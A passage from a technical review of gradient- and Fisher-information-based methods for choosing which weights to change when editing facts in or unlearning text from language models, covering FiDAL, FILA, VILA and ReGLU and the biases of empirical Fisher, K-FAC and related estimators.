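| Random choice (average of three) | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| Causal tracing | 0.858 | 0.704 | 0.942 | 0.751 |
| LGA | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.782 |

In this model, the layer LGA selected was the best for installing the new answer but the worst for preserving other answers. Contrary to the formal argument's prediction of good preservation, it preserved them less well than randomly chosen layers did. In the other two models, LGA and causal tracing preserved other answers about equally well.

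LGA's clearest advantage is its speed. On GPT-2 XL it was about 30 to 60 times as fast as an exhaustive search, which edits at every layer and compares the results. Causal tracing was sometimes no faster than the exhaustive search. SaLEM took about as long as LGA, so the speedup comes from using gradients, regardless of how the score combines them.

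## What has Fisher information added to the choice of weights?

A gradient for one fact doesn't show what else would change along with the model's answer. Fisher information could in principle show this, but the result depends heavily on which prompts go into the average. FiDAL, a method for choosing which matrices to edit, uses only the fact to be edited. FILA, a method for making a model forget a body of text, compares the text to forget with text to keep.

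### FiDAL: scoring matrices after a trial fit

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that shallow layers mainly handle syntax, middle layers facts and deep layers more abstract meaning, so no single layer can suit every edit. FiDAL therefore chooses afresh for each fact. It starts by attaching a trainable modulation to every MLP matrix W in the model:

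W̃ = W ⊙ (1 + abᵀ).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the weight Wⱼₖ becomes Wⱼₖ(1 + aⱼbₖ). The vector a has one entry per row of the matrix and b has one per column, so the modulation needs few parameters. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, a and b together have 20,480 entries, compared with 67 million weights in the matrix.

With the original weights frozen, FiDAL trains all the modulations together for 60 steps to lower the loss on the fact. It then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of a and b, squares it, and gives a matrix with M rows and N columns the score

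score = Σⱼ F(aⱼ) + (M/N) Σₖ F(bₖ),

where F stands for the squared gradient. The matrices with the highest scores, usually the top one or two, go to an existing editing method, which changes them and leaves the rest of the model alone.

Xu and colleagues call F the Fisher information, but there is only one fact to average over, so the empirical Fisher is just a squared gradient. Ranking matrices by the sum of their squared gradients gives the same order as ranking them by the length of the gradient, which SaLEM and Gradient Tracing do in their own ways. FiDAL differs mainly in taking the gradient after the trial fit.

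The paper defines the loss for a generic query and object without specifying whether the object is the old answer or the new one. It is probably the new one, since a model that already answers "Seattle" needs no training to do so. On that reading, the 60 steps have already moved the model towards "Paris", and the gradient shows how sensitive the loss on "Paris" still is to changes in each matrix. This measures how readily a matrix adapts to the new answer. Xu and colleagues describe the high-scoring matrices as important for encoding the target knowledge, but a matrix could adapt readily to "Paris" without having helped to store "Seattle".

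The weights that store a fact are not always the best place to intervene, even when they are known. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) injected synthetic facts through known sets of weights and then tried to erase them. A score designed to detect storage identified the right weights with an AUROC of 0.981 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 targets. A low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to a weight matrix, gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

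FiDAL's score also depends on things that have little to do with the fact. If G is the gradient with respect to the modulated matrix, the gradient for aⱼ is Σₖ GⱼₖWⱼₖbₖ. A matrix can therefore score highly because its weights are large, or because b grew during the trial fit. The derivation in the paper's appendix divides by the squared entries of a and b, which would offset some of that growth, but Xu and colleagues drop these factors because the edited models perform about equally well without them. The score also depends on the matrix's shape through the factor M/N, which is 4 for the first matrix and ¼ for the second in an MLP whose middle layer is four times as wide as its input.

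### Does choosing a matrix for each fact help?

Xu and colleagues added FiDAL to three editing methods and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B with a set of false facts derived from Wikidata. UnKE normally retrains one whole layer, while AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge intact. In the table, "aliases" is accuracy when the question uses another name for the subject, and "reasoning" is accuracy on questions that build on the new fact. Forgetfulness accuracy measures locality for relations with several correct objects. For example, if an editor changes one of an actor's films, the model should still know the others.

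| Method | Edit success | Aliases | Reasoning | Forgetfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| MEMIT with FiDAL | 98.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 52.8 |
| UnKE | 99.4 | 76.8 | 35.3 | 48.6 |
| UnKE with FiDAL | 99.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 75.2 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit with FiDAL | 99.2 | 81.4 | 38.8 | 63.4 |

Edit success was already close to 100% and barely changed. The largest gain was in forgetfulness accuracy, which rose by 12.5 points with UnKE but only 2.6 with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit on its own did almost as well on that measure as UnKE with FiDAL, so a better editing step may provide much of the benefit. FiDAL modestly increased the running time for 100 edits with UnKE, from 0.47 to 0.57 hours.

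Editing more matrices made the new fact slightly more robust but did more damage to other facts. Going from one matrix to five raised accuracy on aliases from 82.1 to 83.5 and on reasoning from 40.1 to 41.6, but lowered forgetfulness accuracy from 61.1 to 56.1. On a dataset of recent facts, however, going from one matrix to two raised the same model's forgetfulness accuracy from 69.5 to 74.2.

FiDAL may therefore preserve more than UnKE partly because it changes less, one matrix rather than a layer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FiDAL still had a forgetfulness accuracy of 56.1, against UnKE's 48.6, when it edited five matrices. The MLPs in this model have three matrices of equal size, so five matrices contain more weights than an entire layer.

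The more serious gap is the lack of a random control. Xu and colleagues compared FiDAL with editing at various fixed layers, all of which did worse, but not with editing a matrix picked at random for each fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) includes such a control, comparing selected components with random components and random MLPs while matching the number of parameters. For FiDAL, one could also edit each fact at the matrix selected for some other fact. If that worked about as well, FiDAL would be finding matrices that are good for editing in general, and choosing a matrix for each fact would add little.

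In a test of the trial fit, results improved with the number of training steps and levelled off after about 40, which suggests that the fit helps. But the zero-step case was ordinary UnKE, so the test doesn't show how well the same score would work on the model before the fit.

FiDAL's results don't necessarily conflict with the finding of Datta and colleagues that one fixed "golden layer" edits most facts about as well as the best layer for each. They chose layers by rewrite accuracy, and FiDAL hardly improves edit success. Its gains are in locality and in how the model uses the new fact, so a fixed layer could be good enough for making the model give the new answer and still be a poor choice for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged.

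### Relative Fisher information

FILA (Fisher-Initialization of Low-rank Adapters) deals with harm to other knowledge more directly. It is half of LoKU (Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning), a method for erasing text that Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. The user supplies a forget set and a retain set. FILA computes the empirical Fisher of every weight on each, with the actual words of the text as targets, and divides one by the other:

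relative Fisher = F̂(forget set) / F̂(retain set).

Cha and colleagues took the empirical Fisher from continual learning, where methods such as elastic weight consolidation use it to protect weights that earlier tasks need. They divide each weight's forget-set score by its retain-set score because reproducing a memorised passage takes general fluency as well as memory of the passage. Weights needed for fluency should score high on both sets, so a high ratio should identify weights needed only for the passage.

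A high ratio is evidence that a weight is selective, but it is a poor measure of how much the weight matters, because the ratio can also be high when the denominator is tiny. Suppose one weight scores 10⁻⁴ on the forget set and 10⁻⁵ on the retain set, and another scores 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. The second has ten times the relative Fisher of the first, though the forget set is ten thousand times less sensitive to it.

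### From a map of weights to an adapter

FILA uses the map to set the starting point of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), not to switch individual weights on or off. LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix W, where B has only a few columns and A has equally few rows. Training changes A and B while W stays frozen. Normally, B starts at zero and A starts with random values. Cha and colleagues found that models with adapters initialized this way often failed to forget the text within 20 epochs (passes through the data), and that stronger attempts to make them forget damaged their general abilities.

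They wanted the adapter to start out containing the part of W that matters most for the forget set. Written out, this means choosing B and A to minimise

Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ (W − BA)ᵢⱼ)²,

where R is the relative Fisher. An error in a weight with a high ratio is expensive, so the adapter should reproduce those weights most closely. With a different importance for every entry, the problem has no closed-form solution. Cha and colleagues therefore give every weight in a row the same importance, the square root of the row's total:

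rᵢ = √(Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ).

The solution now takes one singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. FILA multiplies each row of W by its rᵢ, computes the SVD of the result, keeps the largest pieces, and divides the rows by rᵢ again. If D is the diagonal matrix of the rᵢ and USVᵀ contains the pieces kept from DW, then

B = D⁻¹US^½ and A = S^½Vᵀ.

Finally, FILA replaces the frozen matrix with W − BA. The frozen part and the adapter still add up to W, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

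The row weights can change which part of W goes into the adapter, but the size of the entries still matters. Suppose W has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the adapter has rank one. An ordinary SVD would put the 3 in the adapter. If the relative Fisher totals for the two rows are 1 and 4, then r is 1 and 2, the rescaled entries are 3 and 4, and the 2 goes into the adapter instead. If the totals are 1 and 2, the rescaled entries are 3 and about 2.83, so the 3 goes into the adapter even though the other row has twice the relative Fisher.

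The simplification also discards most of the detail about individual weights. FILA computes an importance for each weight but ends up with only one for each row of W, which produces one entry of the layer's output. Since the adapter's matrices can change freely during training, the selection influences the directions in which training starts more than it restricts which weights can change.

That head start could speed up training even without any Fisher information. Under plain gradient descent, one step of size η changes the adapter's contribution by about

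−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG),

where G is the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix. With the usual start, B is zero and the second term vanishes. With FILA, both terms are present, and A and B contain some of the largest components of W. FILA was inspired by PiSSA, which starts an adapter from an ordinary SVD of the weights, so PiSSA would be the natural control for separating the effect of the Fisher weights from the effect of starting with a large adapter.

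### Faster forgetting, and its side effects

In their main experiment, Cha and colleagues trained GPT-Neo models of three sizes to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens, with text from Wikipedia as the retain set. The passages came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge (TDEC), a collection of training text that language models are known to reproduce. They repeated the experiment with five forget sets, and counted forgetting as successful once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen.

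They combined FILA with two losses. Gradient difference raises the usual loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Because −log p has no upper limit, the first part can keep pushing after the text is gone. The other half of LoKU is a replacement for that part, called the inverted hinge loss:

L = 1 + p(true token) − p(most likely other token).

This loss lies between 0 and 2, and it makes the runner-up more probable than the true token without driving the true token's probability towards zero indefinitely. The table gives the results for adapters of rank 16, with perplexity measured on general text.

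| Model (perplexity before) | Loss | Epochs, usual start | Epochs, FILA | Perplexity, usual start | Perplexity, FILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M (17.8) | Gradient difference | 8.6 | 7.4 | 129.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-Neo 125M (17.8) | Inverted hinge | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (11.5) | Gradient difference | 19.3 | 7.8 | 31.8 | 54.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (11.5) | Inverted hinge | 20.0 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
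| GPT-Neo 2.7B (10.4) | Gradient difference | 14.0 | 6.8 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (10.4) | Inverted hinge | 17.8 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

FILA reduced the number of epochs needed in every row of the table, but its effect on the rest of the model depended on the loss. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, gradient difference needed fewer than half as many epochs with FILA, but perplexity rose from 31.8 to 54.5 and the score for generating dialogue fell from 9.7 to 5.5. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA accelerates whatever the loss does, including gradient difference's tendency to diverge. The drop in general performance makes it doubtful that the adapter had isolated weights that matter only to the forget set, because training such weights faster should have harmed performance on the forget set and little else.

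FILA helped or did no harm when combined with the inverted hinge loss, but most of the improvement over gradient difference came from the loss. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss lowered perplexity from 31.8 to 14.9, and adding FILA lowered it to 14.7. Cha and colleagues found that training all the weights with the same loss protected the models better than FILA did, with lower perplexity in all three (18.1, 11.0 and 10.7). So FILA is best seen as a way to recover some of what LoRA loses by training only about 1% of the parameters.

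They also tested on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all the answers and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model after forgetting with a reference model that never learned those authors. Papers usually report its base-10 logarithm, where 0 is ideal and a value below about −1.3 means the two models differ significantly at the 5% level.

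The results resembled those on TDEC. Gradient difference lost a lot of general ability with or without FILA. FILA helped the inverted hinge loss reach a good forget quality sooner, but unlearning sometimes went too far. When Llama2-7B was trained to forget 10% of the authors using adapters of rank 8 or 16, forget quality peaked and then fell, because the model's odd behaviour on the forgotten authors began to reveal which ones they were. Outside a benchmark, users have no reference model for comparison, so they couldn't tell when to stop.

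FILA computes the same map whichever forgetting loss follows. Results from Qian and colleagues suggest this is a mistake. When they selected weights separately for two closely related forgetting losses, the two equal-sized sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. Their alternative, Intervention Score, starts from the update that the chosen loss would make. For each group of weights, it estimates the update's effect on a test loss as the inner product of the update and the gradient of the test loss. A group scores highly if its update is predicted to produce forgetting, do little harm to text the model should keep, and have little effect on neutral text. Combined with a step that can revise the selection during training, the score beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons on a version of TOFU, though several margins were close to zero.

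### VILA and the non-zero mean

In *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object to how FILA computes the Fisher information. The Fisher information is the variance of the gradient of log p, but FILA computes the mean of the squared gradient. The two are equal only if the mean gradient is zero.

With answers drawn from the model itself, it always is. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, their rates of change sum to zero:

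Σᵧ p(y) ∂log p(y)/∂θ = Σᵧ ∂p(y)/∂θ = 0.

This no longer follows when the answers come from given text. Kim and colleagues instead require the forget set to have the same distribution as the full training data. This condition seems to rely on a separate fact, that the gradient averaged over all the training data should be near zero once training has converged. Either way, they are right that a hand-picked forget set can have a mean gradient far from zero.

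Their method, VILA (Variance-based Importance estimation and efficient Low-rank Adaptation), subtracts the square of the mean:

Var(g) = mean(g²) − (mean(g))².

It then uses the ratio of the two variances, forget set over retain set, in place of relative Fisher.

This makes the score a variance, which may not be the right measure. Suppose a forget set has two passages. One weight has a gradient of 3 on both passages, and another has 3 on the first passage and −3 on the second. The mean square is 9 for both weights, but the variance is 0 for the first weight and 9 for the second, so VILA would treat the first weight as irrelevant. Yet training the model to forget both passages would move the first weight and not the second, whose gradients cancel.

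The subtraction also doesn't recover the true Fisher. In the one-logit model, suppose the right answer to every prompt in the forget set has probability 0.9. Every gradient then has the same value, and the empirical Fisher for the logit is 0.01, while the true Fisher is 0.09. The subtraction reduces the score to zero, which is further from the true value than 0.01 was.

The correction nevertheless helped in the experiments. Kim and colleagues added it to FILA, changed nothing else, and tested Phi-1.5B on TOFU. Averaged over the three forget-set sizes, the logarithm of forget quality improved by 1.94 with gradient difference, 2.17 with the inverted hinge loss and 1.02 with negative preference optimization.

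Other results from the same model cast doubt on whether the variance argument explains the gain. Kim and colleagues also tried a map based on the size of the mean gradient, which is the quantity VILA removes, and one based on the mean absolute gradient. With gradient difference, the average log forget quality was −7.45 for the mean gradient, −7.35 for the mean absolute gradient, −7.32 for VILA and −8.75 for FILA. Using only the mean therefore worked about as well as removing it. VILA was clearly ahead with the inverted hinge loss, at −1.28 against −3.12 for FILA and about −3.3 for the two alternatives. But for the smallest forget set, the mean gradient did best with this loss too (−0.39, against −1.85 for VILA).

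VILA is also faster than FILA, which needs a gradient for every weight in the model. On Llama2-7B, FILA's map took 9.1 GPU hours for the 10% forget set, while training the model again without the forgotten authors took only 2.08. Retraining is quick on TOFU because it only repeats a short round of fine-tuning, whereas removing text from a model's original training data would mean starting from the beginning. Still, 9.1 hours is long for a preparatory step. VILA attaches small random adapters, computes gradients only for their matrices A and B, and estimates the variance for a full weight matrix from the product of the two variances. This reduced the whole unlearning process from 9.22 GPU hours to 0.36, and storage for the maps from 25 GB to 0.3 GB. Because the approximation loses some accuracy, the correction's average improvement over FILA fell from 1.94 to 1.43 with gradient difference,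 and from 1.02 to 0.15 with negative preference optimization.

### Do shared weights defeat the whole approach?

A better estimate won't help if no weight matters mainly for the forget set. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) offer this as a hypothesis about why FILA and VILA struggle. They base it on superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If a single weight helps represent many concepts, the weights that matter for an unwanted passage will often matter for other text as well, including text in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Even accurate scores for individual weights could then fail to separate the weights that matter for the passage from those that matter for other text.

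Scoring each output of a layer separately can miss a difference between the forget set and the retain set. Suppose a layer has two outputs that always rise and fall together on the forget set, while on the retain set one rises by as much as the other falls. If each output varies equally on both sets, the ratio computed for each output is 1, which doesn't distinguish the sets. But the sum of the two outputs varies only on the forget set, so an update along that direction would affect the forget set and leave the retain set untouched.

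ReGLU (Representation-Guided Low-rank Unlearning) looks for directions like this. It runs a sample of both sets through the model, collects the output vectors of each layer, and forms the matrix

C = (1 − β)C_F − βC_R,

where C_F and C_R are the averages of hhᵀ over the outputs h on the forget set and the retain set, and β sets how much weight to give retention. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which outputs are large on the forget set and small on the retain set. ReGLU starts the adapter with B = Q and A = QᵀW, where the columns of Q are those eigenvectors. During training, it adds a penalty when the columns of B overlap with the main directions of the retain set's outputs.

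Superposition still partly affects this approach, because the directions for different concepts must also overlap if a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. But the approach uses the relations between outputs, which row weights leave out, and its starting point can be chosen without gradients.

On TOFU, Xiao and colleagues found that ReGLU had the best average forget quality for both models and both losses they tested. Its lead over FILA was negligible with gradient difference on Phi-1.5B (−7.3 against −7.5) but large with the inverted hinge loss on Llama-2-7B, where ReGLU averaged −2.4 against −6.9 for FILA and −7.2 for VILA. All the reported models kept at least 95% of their original general ability.

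How much weight can these figures bear? Kim and colleagues tested FILA and VILA on the same benchmark, with the same base model, the same loss and the same 95% rule, and got very different numbers:

| Log forget quality, Llama-2-7B, inverted hinge loss (1% / 5% / 10% of authors) | Kim and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −3.30 / −15.46 / −19.31 | −2.9 / −14.0 / −16.9 |
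| Usual start | −3.30 / −12.53 / −7.70 | −2.9 / −14.3 / −16.6 |
| FILA | −3.30 / −0.95 / −0.47 | −2.2 / −11.2 / −7.5 |
| VILA | −1.27 / −0.20 / −0.40 | −2.5 / −8.2 / −11.1 |
| ReGLU | not tested | −0.7 / −5.4 / −1.1 |

On the two larger forget sets, Kim and colleagues report a better result for VILA than Xiao and colleagues report for ReGLU. The starting models differ slightly, and details such as adapter rank matter a good deal. In one test, raising the rank from 8 to 32 improved ReGLU's score for 10% of the authors from −3.3 to −1.4. ReGLU did better within one set of experiments, but that doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned VILA.

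Comparing ReGLU with FILA and VILA also doesn't isolate the choice of directions, because only ReGLU adds a penalty during training. Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU's starting point with and without the penalty on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which lower accuracy means more forgetting. With gradient difference, the starting point alone brought average accuracy to 39.9%, slightly worse than VILA's 38.1%, and adding the penalty brought it to 35.1%. With the inverted hinge loss, the starting point alone brought accuracy to 44.0%, better than VILA's 51.0% and FILA's 48.8%. Both Fisher methods did worse with this loss than the usual random start, which reached 47.2%.

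Measurements of the trained adapters are also mixed. Xiao and colleagues scored how far each adapter's output directions were from the main directions of the retain set, with 1 meaning no overlap. The full ReGLU scored 0.87 and FILA 0.70, as expected if the objection is right. But VILA, which relies on the importance of individual weights, scored 0.82, the same as ReGLU without its penalty, even though ReGLU is designed to look for the retain set's directions and avoid them. None of these tests measures whether the weights that FILA and VILA emphasise serve many concepts at once, so superposition remains a plausible explanation that they have not directly tested.

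*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later took an approach similar to ReGLU's. It confines updates to directions that the retain set's representations hardly use, but doesn't compare its method with LoKU or ReGLU.

Forget quality measures a model's outputs, so a method can score well on TOFU by suppressing an answer that the model's weights still encode. Boglioni and colleagues tested unlearning methods on models in which they knew where the information was stored. Methods with strong results on outputs were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the supposedly forgotten information.

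## When does a squared gradient measure a weight's importance?

Most Fisher scores in work on language models are squared gradients, computed for each weight using answers from a dataset. Using them to measure importance assumes that the dataset's answers can stand in for the model's own, that each weight acts independently, that scores are comparable across layers, and that the slope at the current weights predicts the effect of a large change. All of these assumptions can fail badly, but each failure has at least a partial remedy.

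### Given answers in place of the model's own

In the one-logit model, the ratio of the empirical Fisher to the true one is

(1 − p)² / p(1 − p) = (1 − p)/p,

which is the odds against the right answer. The true Fisher is 0.0099 both for a fact with probability 0.99 and for one with probability 0.01, because the model is equally certain in both cases, once of the right answer and once of a wrong one. But the empirical Fisher rises from 0.0001 to 0.9801, so it is 9,801 times as large for the fact the model rejects as for the fact it knows.

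The distortion also affects averages. Suppose a model predicts 199 words of a passage with probability 0.99 and one word with probability 0.01, and a certain weight affects all 200 logits equally. The squared gradients for the 199 words sum to 0.0199, and the squared gradient for the single word is 0.9801, so about 98% of the weight's score for the passage comes from the one word the model hasn't memorised.

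Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only if the model can represent the real distribution of answers and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover that distribution. The usual justification for the empirical Fisher requires only that the model fit the data well. They illustrate the first condition with logistic regressions on artificial data. When the data violated the model's assumptions, the empirical Fisher could be arbitrarily wrong even at the best fit. Those models still classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions held.

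Large networks tend to fail the second condition. They can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which drives every example's gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher, towards zero. In the regression problems that Kunstner and colleagues analyse, the true Fisher need not shrink. In a language model both shrink as p approaches 1, but the true Fisher shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and the empirical Fisher in proportion to (1 − p)².

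The one-logit model also shows what agreement would take. Imagine many prompts for which the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.9, and suppose that this answer is right 90% of the time. The empirical Fisher averages 0.1² over the hits and 0.9² over the misses:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09,

exactly the true value. If we drop the misses, the average falls to 0.01. Researchers do just that when they collect facts a model knows or passages it has memorised, so the way they choose examples can produce the discrepancy even in a well-calibrated model.

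The simplest remedy is to draw an answer from the model and square its gradient. Kunstner and colleagues note that one draw per prompt takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher and gives the right value on average. Some implementations use the model's most likely answer instead, which brings back the bias, and at p = 0.99 the score is again 0.0001. But random draws are noisy when the model is confident. At p = 0.99, a draw has a 99% chance of yielding 0.0001 and a 1% chance of yielding 0.9801, and there is a 37% chance that 100 draws include no wrong answer.

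It is possible to avoid sampling by computing a gradient for every possible answer and weighting each square by the answer's probability, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens this is expensive. Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, proposes a cheaper method that needs one backward pass per batch. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the answers to all the prompts, after multiplying each by the square root of its probability and by a random sign:

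h = Σₓ Σᵧ ±√p(y | x) · log p(y | x).

The estimate is the square of h's gradient, with the √p factors held constant. Squaring creates products between different answers, but their signs are random, so they average to zero and the expected estimate is the true Fisher information. For any weight, the estimate's standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value, and averaging over batches reduces it.

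Sun compared both estimates with the exact diagonal Fisher on 8,192 examples per task. For a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average error was 53.9 times the true value with the empirical Fisher and 0.16 times with the new estimate. For a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the errors were 1.15 and 0.18. A few weights with tiny true scores can dominate an average of ratios, so 53.9 may exaggerate the typical error. These classifiers choose between two or three labels, and the new estimate still needs a comparable test on next-word prediction. It took about as long to compute as the empirical Fisher, so saving time is a weak reason for using the given answers.

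### Weights that act together

The diagonal Fisher leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights affect the model only through their sum, and the Fisher information for that sum is f. Each weight then has a diagonal score of f. If both move by ε, the diagonal predicts a KL divergence of

½(fε² + fε²) = fε².

But the sum has moved by 2ε, so the divergence is ½f(2ε)² = 2fε², twice what the diagonal predicts. If one weight moves up by ε and the other down by ε, the sum stays the same and the divergence is zero, but the diagonal still predicts fε². If n such weights all move up by ε, the sum moves by nε and the divergence is n times the prediction.

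Updates that install a fact are especially prone to this error. A gradient step moves every weight in the direction that helps the new answer, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. For a single prompt in the one-logit model, let cⱼ be the rate at which weight j changes the logit. A step along the gradient costs more than the diagonal predicts by a factor of

(Σ cⱼ²)² / Σ cⱼ⁴.

The factor is 1 if only one weight matters and n if n weights matter equally. The error is usually smaller for a Fisher averaged over varied prompts, because a step aligned with one prompt's gradient may not align with the gradients of the others.

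K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, restores some of the missing interactions. For the linear layer v = Wk, the gradient at one token is δkᵀ, so the exact Fisher entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₗₘ is the average of δᵢδₗkⱼkₘ. K-FAC averages the errors and the inputs separately and multiplies the results. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes this step as replacing a sum of products with a product of two sums. It leaves two matrices per layer,

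A = average of kkᵀ and B = average of δδᵀ,

and a change U to the weights has an estimated cost of ½ tr(BUAUᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, the exact Fisher has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and B together have 285 million, roughly four times the number of weights. K-FAC also handles the two-weight example correctly if the weights share an output and always receive the same input, because A includes how their inputs vary together.

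ROME's matrix C, like A, is an average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Among the changes to W that make the layer output v′ for the key k, the one with the smallest K-FAC penalty is exactly ROME's update with A in place of C. It does not depend on B. ROME therefore already accounts for interactions between a layer's inputs, which a diagonal score would miss.

However, K-FAC can be worse than the diagonal for locating facts. Suppose one prompt uses only input 1 and produces an error only at output 1, and another uses only input 2 and produces an error only at output 2, with every non-zero value equal to 1. The exact scores are ½ for the weight from input 1 to output 1, ½ for the weight from input 2 to output 2, and zero for the other two weights. K-FAC gives all four weights a score of ¼ because it doesn't preserve the pairing of inputs with errors that would distinguish the two facts.

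K-FAC also treats layers as independent, so it can't represent a change in one layer that offsets a change in another. It also leaves open which answers to use when computing the gradients. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) show how to build K-FAC from either the true or the empirical Fisher, and the empirical version has the same bias as before. They describe the method as tedious to implement and hard to test, which may help explain why diagonal scores remain popular.

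### Comparing scores between layers

Fisher scores can differ between layers for reasons that don't affect the network's output, yet many methods rank weights from the whole network in one list or compare layers by their total scores. If two consecutive layers have only a ReLU between them (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero), we can multiply the first layer's weights and constant terms by a positive number a and divide the second layer's weights by a without changing the output for any input. A change of a given size to a first-layer weight then has an effect a times smaller, so the first layer's Fisher scores fall by a factor of a². The second layer's scores rise by the same factor. With a = 10, the ratio between the two layers' scores changes by a factor of 10,000.

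Transformers allow similar rescaling. The value matrix of an attention head feeds into an output matrix with no non-linear step between them, so we can scale one up and the other down. Stoehr and colleagues found that one head's value matrix had unusually large gradients, which could partly reflect the matrix's scale. A distortion by a factor of 10,000 is unlikely, because training doesn't set scales at random and weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) tends to balance such pairs of matrices. Smaller distortions could still change which layer ranks first.

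The full Fisher matrix doesn't have this problem when we use it to measure a particular change to the weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states in a theorem that the Fisher norm of a change is the same however we parameterise the model. If the weights are ten times as large, the equivalent change is also ten times as large, but the Fisher scores are smaller and cancel the increase. The problem arises when we treat single entries of the matrix as properties of single weights.

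One simple fix is to multiply each score by the square of its weight. Rescaling multiplies w² by a² and divides F by a², so w²F stays the same. Fisher pruning, a method for deleting weights, estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight became zero as ½w²F. FiDAL benefits similarly because its modulations multiply each gradient by the corresponding weight, so the influence of weight size on its scores is less of a flaw than it first appears. The relative Fisher in FILA is also unchanged by rescaling, because the factor of a² cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

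### From a small change to a large one

Even the exact Fisher matrix describes only the region near the current weights. If an edit lowers the logit of an answer whose initial probability is 0.99, the true Fisher predicts a KL divergence of ½ × 0.0099 × (change in the logit)². The table compares this prediction with the actual KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

| Probability after the edit | Predicted divergence | Actual divergence |
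|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 |
| 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.637 |
| 0.01 | 0.418 | 4.503 |

The prediction is about a fifth too low for the smallest change and almost 11 times too low for the largest. It is too low because p(1 − p) grows from 0.0099 to 0.25 as the probability falls to one half, which makes the model 25 times as sensitive, and the starting slope doesn't reflect this increase. With the empirical Fisher, the prediction for the last row would be 0.004, about a thousand times too low.

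This example assumes that the logit changes in proportion to the weights. In a real network, the slopes of the logit also change as the weights change, which could make the error larger or smaller. Replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" is a change about as large as the one in the last row.

One remedy is to measure the slope at points along the change instead of extrapolating from its start. Integrated gradients do this for a neuron's activation, and a similar calculation could add up slopes along the path from the old weights to the new ones. It is often simpler to make the edit and compare the model's predictions on a sample of other prompts before and after. This requires a forward pass for each prompt and each candidate edit, so it suits a shortlist of layers better than a search through billions of weights.

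### How many examples give a stable score?

*Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) shows that the variance of a sampled diagonal score is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. The noise also differs between groups of weights. A score depends on squared gradients, but its variance depends on their fourth powers, so scores are least reliable for weights that matter a great deal for a few inputs and hardly at all for the rest. Sun gives an example in which the error relative to the true value has no upper limit.

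A squared gradient computed on a random sample of prompts is likely to understate the importance of a weight that serves one rare fact. If the weight matters for one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none of those prompts. The weight's score would then be close to zero, and an editor who relied on it would treat the weight as safe to change.

Published sample sizes vary with the score's purpose. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 examples to come close to the true Fisher. In *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024) computed BERT's empirical Fisher on all of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on random fractions of it. The table shows the correlation between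 the scores from the full dataset and those from each fraction, averaged across layers.

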